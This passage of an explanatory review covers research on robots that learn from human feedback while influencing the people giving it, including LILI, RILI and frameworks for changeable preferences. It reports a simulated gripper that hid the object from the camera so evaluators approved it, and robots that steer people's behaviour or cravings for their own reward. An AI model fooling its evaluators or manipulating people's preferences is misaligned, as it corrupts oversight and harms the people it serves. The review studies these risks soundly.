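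The arm and the virtual dog also followed fixed plans instead of really learning, which let the researchers control what people saw. When a robot does learn, the person's feedback changes its behaviour, which then changes the person's next feedback. The TurtleBot did learn this way, but from a single expert trainer.

Research on mutual adaptation is growing. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) found 77 reports published before January 2024, more than half of them from the last few years. Some had fewer than ten participants. Dallas and colleagues also cite a study of how people perceive a continually learning robot over repeated interactions.

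To find out why feedback changes over weeks, researchers would need to compare people whose robot learns with people whose robot stays the same, over the same length of time. If only the first group gave less praise, they would be responding to the robot's improvement. If both groups did, they might be getting used to the robot or growing tired of teaching.

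## What if the robot changes the person it is learning from?

People change how they give feedback as they get used to a robot, even if the robot isn't designed to change them. But a robot that searches for high rewards may also change people systematically, because that can be the easiest way to get more reward.

A robot can affect what a person does, sees, and wants. An autonomous car can make a driver brake by merging in front of them. A robot hand can block the camera a person is watching through. A kitchen robot can make its owner crave sugar by repeatedly serving sugary breakfasts.

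If the robot changes only the person's behaviour, it can still infer their objective, but it has to account for its own influence on what they did. For example, a driver with a robot car right in front of them has to brake regardless of their preferences, so their braking is no evidence that they like driving slowly.

Feedback is harder to correct when the robot blocks the evaluator's view. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated gripper and judged whether it was grasping an object. The gripper moved between the camera and the object, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp. Their goal had not changed and they honestly reported what they saw, but their approval rewarded the gripper for blocking the view. A second camera would probably have revealed the problem, since more feedback from the same camera would only have reinforced this behavior.

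*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more general remedy, which is to score behaviour by how the person would judge it if their beliefs were correct. This works only if the robot can tell which of the person's beliefs are wrong.

If the person's preferences change, there is no longer a single objective to infer, and the designer has to decide which preferences count.

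### Predicting how someone will respond next time

Most robotics research on this subject concerns behaviour. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that repeatedly meets the same person or robot. They assume the other agent has a latent strategy, a hidden variable z that summarises its current behaviour. For a driver who often meets the same autonomous car, z might represent following or avoiding the car. The strategy stays the same during each meeting but can change before the next, depending on what the robot did.

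Their method, LILI, trains three neural networks together:

1. An encoder takes the states, actions and rewards that the robot recorded in the last interaction, and outputs a prediction of z for the next one.
2. A decoder uses z to predict the states and rewards that the robot will experience in that next interaction. Training makes these predictions as accurate as possible, so z comes to contain whatever the robot needs to know about the other agent. Nobody has to label the strategies.
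3. A policy chooses the robot's actions based on its current state and z. Training maximises the robot's total reward over many interactions.

The long-term reward in step 3 leads to influence. Suppose the car earns 10 points for slowing a driver by braking sharply, but the driver then avoids the car on every later trip, so it earns nothing more. If the car slows gradually, it earns 6 points on each trip because the driver keeps following. Braking sharply earns more on a single trip, but if each later trip counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, slowing gradually earns 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 points in total, compared with 10 for braking sharply.

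Xie and colleagues tested LILI in four simulated environments and on two robot arms playing air hockey. Between rounds, the opposing arm changed its aim to avoid the place where the learning arm had last blocked the puck. The learning arm learned this pattern and used it to draw shots towards the place where it blocked best. LILI did better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

In LILI, engineers supply the robot's reward, so the robot needs to know only how the other agent will react and does not infer what that agent wants. A similar encoder could help a robot track how a person currently gives feedback, but the robot would still need a human model to infer an objective from that feedback.

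### Partners who respond in different ways

LILI assumes that every partner changes strategy according to the same rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a robot that pushes coloured blocks across a table to a person, who stacks them. Some people use the nearest block as the base of the tower, while others put it on top. A robot that has learned to influence the first group will end up with an upside-down tower when it works with the second.

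RILI's encoder therefore takes several past interactions as input instead of one, which is enough to identify the rule the current partner follows. The robot first trains with a range of partners. With a new partner, it keeps its policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then samples motions it used with earlier partners and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. This is faster than starting again, because the robot can already push blocks and has to learn only how this person responds.

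In simulation, a robot had to catch a hidden partner on a circle, overtake a car that changed lanes, or reach for the same object as its partner. The partner followed one of three rules and had a 1% chance of switching rules after each interaction. RILI earned more reward than LILI and SILI, a variant of LILI that steers partners towards a constant strategy.

Parekh and colleagues then asked 18 people to build 35 towers each with a robot arm. The arm's reward depended on how many blocks ended up in a particular order that the participants didn't know. RILI learned to space the blocks so that people picked them up in the order it needed, including people who followed a rule it had not practised with. SILI often placed all four blocks at similar distances, so people built more or less random towers.

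The researchers told participants which rule to follow because they feared everyone would otherwise build from the bottom up. The study therefore shows that a robot can exploit a fairly steady habit. It doesn't show whether a robot can adapt when people form and drop habits on their own. Only three people tested each combination of robot and rule.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, gave people more freedom. In a virtual game of tag, 22 participants hid on the edge of a circle and a robot tried to reach them. They could choose their own tactics, as long as they moved no more than a quarter of the way round between rounds. The robot started with no experience, and its designers never told it when a new person took over. Over 15,000 rounds, the robot caught people 37% more often with RILI than with LILI. Towards the end, people playing against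 the robot with RILI hid more often in the half of the circle nearest to its starting point, where they were easier to reach.

That is far more practice than a household robot would get. In a second study, Parekh and Losey first trained a robot arm with simulated partners, then had it work with 11 people for 30 rounds per method. In each round, the person chose one of five blocks, and the arm received a higher reward the closer it reached to that block. LILI picked the safe middle block 87% of the time, although people chose it in only 34% of rounds. RILI varied its choices roughly as people did and matched more blocks than LILI with 10 of the 11 participants. The participants had agreed to keep to one pattern throughout, so the study is better evidence that the robot adapted to people than that it influenced them.

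Parekh and Losey also derive a limit on how badly RILI is likely to do, on average, with new partners. The limit applies only if these partners come from the same population as the robot's training partners. In simulation, RILI's performance dropped at first with partners who followed unfamiliar rules, and it needed up to 1,000 interactions to recover.

### Why influence fades

People may stop responding to a robot once they know what it does. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested this with an autonomous car that tried to slow people down on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car assumed that drivers would always choose the best response to its movements, and treated each encounter with a driver as a separate game.

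In an online version, 45 people watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another 10 drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the car 36 times. By the end, the online participants passed it significantly more often than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The simulator drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings. They had practised without the other car until they drove expertly, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change.

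To maintain its influence, a robot has to predict how its actions will change the person's way of responding. Sagheb and colleagues describe the person with three equations:

- a = π(s, z). The person's action depends on the visible situation s and their current strategy z, such as driving defensively.
- z′ = g₁(s, a_R, a, z, φ). Their next strategy depends on what the robot does, a_R, and on a response rule φ, such as "slow down when a car cuts in".
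- φ′ = g₂(s, a_R, a, φ). The response rule can also change, for example after the car has cut in too often.

The robot can see s but not z or φ, so it assigns probabilities to their possible values and updates those probabilities as it watches the person. This makes its planning problem a mixed-observability Markov decision process, meaning that only part of the state is visible.

Suppose the car is 80% sure that a driver's rule is to yield when it cuts in. Otherwise, the driver has learned to speed up. Drivers would yield 90% of the time under the first rule and 20% under the second. If the driver speeds up once, the probability of the yielding rule falls to (0.8 · 0.1) / (0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.8), or 33%. The car can also work out that cutting in again makes the driver more likely to switch rules, and cut in only when it matters.

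The earlier methods are simplified versions of this one. LILI keeps φ constant. RILI can detect that a partner's rule has changed, but treats the change as random rather than caused by the robot. In three simulated tasks, robots using the full framework influenced their partners significantly more often over 100 interactions than robots using RILI's approach.

The full planning problem is often too hard to solve, so designers have to simplify it. Sagheb and colleagues did this for a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of people carrying blocks across a room. Their method rewards the drone for keeping people unsure about its objective. In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding early and yielding only when somebody was very close.

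Eleven people crossed paths with this unpredictable drone 25 times and with a predictable one 25 times. Influence was measured by how long the drone spent backing away, and the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time doing so. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got to know the predictable drone, but that trend was not significant (p = 0.09). Making a robot unpredictable is the opposite of using displays and signals to help teachers understand it, and a designer would need a good reason to do this with a flying machine around people.

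In the last study, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the autonomous car, making 30 highway and 30 intersection trips with each. One version was based on the assumption that drivers always respond in the same way, another added random noise to the same plan, and the third used a near-exact solution of the full framework. People made less progress with the third car than with the others in both settings. The third car had fewer collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Random movements alone can't explain the result, since adding noise didn't have the same effect.

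The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat 600 trips per setting as independent when only 20 people made them. Participants found the third car harder to predict than the others and said they had to change their own driving more.

### Influence for whose benefit?

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential if it changes how the person behaves and earns the robot more reward than its original policy did. Neither condition requires the person to benefit. In the driving studies, participants earned more points and the car lost more the faster they drove, so the car succeeded by making people do worse at their own task. Slowing drivers down near road works might be good for them, but the definition would count it as influence whether or not it helped them.

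Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence also leaves out accidental effects. If cars that keep cutting in make drivers more aggressive, but the cars gain nothing from it, this isn't influence under their definition. Carroll and colleagues instead compare what happens to a person's preferences with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, and they count any difference as influence, regardless of who benefits.

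The choice of definition matters more when the robot's reward comes from the person's feedback, because the robot can then increase its reward by serving the person better or by making them easier to satisfy.

### Which preferences should the robot serve?

Carroll and colleagues represent changing preferences with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action changes the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the result. Here an action can also change θ, which stands for everything in the person's mind that affects their judgement, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions:

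P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each version of the person, θ, has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can get different scores from different versions. If no policy is best under every R_θ, the problem is normatively ambiguous, meaning the model alone does not determine what the system should do.

Their main example is an AI system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. We can apply the same numbers to the kitchen robot. Suppose its owner wants to avoid sugar and scores a sugary breakfast at −100. After eating one, they crave sugar and would score the next one at +100. A plain breakfast always scores 0 and removes the craving. The table gives the total score for serving sugar every morning.

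| Number of mornings | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences at each moment | Judged by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

Plain breakfasts always score 0, so a robot that follows the owner's initial preferences never serves sugar. A robot that follows their final preferences serves sugar from the first morning, because the owner will approve afterwards. A robot that follows their preferences at each moment serves plain food if it plans for one morning and sugar if it plans for three, because over three mornings the later enjoyment outweighs the first unpleasant breakfast.

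A person's initial preferences are not necessarily the right ones. The same numbers could describe a rehabilitation robot that coaxes a reluctant patient into exercises they hate on the first day and value from then on. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the robot's influence seem desirable.

A robot can also hold people to the preferences they had when it first learned from them. If its owner already craved sugar then, the robot will keep the craving going even if the owner later wants to stop. Asking again from time to time may not help, because a person with the craving will say they want more sugar.

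Serving a person's initial preferences does not always prevent influence, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him unhappy.

### Eight criteria and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for what a system should maximise when preferences can change.

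| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Reward judged by preferences at each moment | Favours influence if the later gains are large enough |
| Reward judged by final preferences | Ignores any earlier objection to being influenced |
| Reward judged by initial preferences | Can lock people in, or make their later selves miserable |
| Reward judged by the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still permit unwanted influence |
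| Reward at each moment, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the system | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| Reward at the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays off immediately |
| Reward judged by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
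| An outcome that no version of the person considers worse than having no system | Often permits only inaction |

They find that each criterion either permits unwanted influence or is too restrictive to be practical. The last criterion, for example, rules out the sugary breakfasts because the owner's original self objects, but it also rules out the rehabilitation exercises because the numbers are the same in both cases.

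The examples are small and made up, so they show that each criterion can fail but not how often it would fail in a real home. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every version of the person's preferences and how they change. A robot would have to learn this, which would make its task even harder. The drone and driving studies offer little help because they measured what people did, not whether their preferences had changed.

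### Limiting influence

One proposed remedy is to limit what the robot can gain by changing people. A robot that plans for only one morning and follows the owner's preferences at the time gains nothing by creating a craving. Carroll and colleagues prove that longer planning can restore the incentive. In their simplified setting, a system can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. A system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch if the average reward afterward is higher than the best it could earn without switching.

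But a system that plans only a short way ahead can also fail to account for the later harmful effects of its influence on people. A website optimized only for the next click may show misleading headlines, even though they make readers trust it less later. Similarly, the car that treated each trip as a separate game kept cutting in while drivers learned to get past it.

A designer could instead forbid the robot from changing how a person's preferences develop. Enforcing this would require knowing how those preferences would have developed without the robot. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that "doing nothing" is difficult to define in practice. If a robot has cooked for its owner for a year, doing nothing could mean serving the usual breakfast or serving none, and either could affect what the owner wants.

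### Asking for consent

Another reply is to ask people which changes they would accept. The owner might let the robot introduce them to new vegetables but not encourage a taste for sugar. The model cannot directly represent this, because its reward functions score what the system does, not changes in people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that an extended version could score those changes too.

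For example, the owner could set a penalty of 250 points for any change that makes them crave sugar. Judged by preferences at each moment, three sugary breakfasts would score 100 − 250 = −150, so the robot would serve plain food. But five would score 300 − 250 = 50, and the robot would serve sugar again. A refusal therefore has to be a rule that the robot may not break, because if the robot plans far enough ahead, the points it expects to gain can outweigh any fixed penalty.

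It is also unclear whether consent should come from the person before or after the change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Obeying the first request would overrule what she wants now, but obeying the second would make the first pointless. Asking for consent before any influence begins at least prevents the robot from influencing the person into giving it, but people can't always foresee how they will feel after a change.

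### Accepting some change as legitimate

The third reply is that some systems are meant to change people, including teaching assistants, therapy chatbots and the rehabilitation robot. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about this, because people already help each other in acceptable ways without an agreed theory of whose preferences count when someone changes.

Designers who take this view still have to decide which changes are legitimate, and they can't work that out from the reward numbers. They could look at how the change comes about. A patient who knows what the exercises are for and can stop at any time has knowledge and control that someone whose robot quietly adds sugar to their breakfast lacks. If every useful action would make some version of the person worse off, Carroll and colleagues recommend asking whether to build the system at all. They also warn that commercial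 incentives will often conflict with users' wellbeing, as they would if the company that made the kitchen robot also sold the breakfast food.
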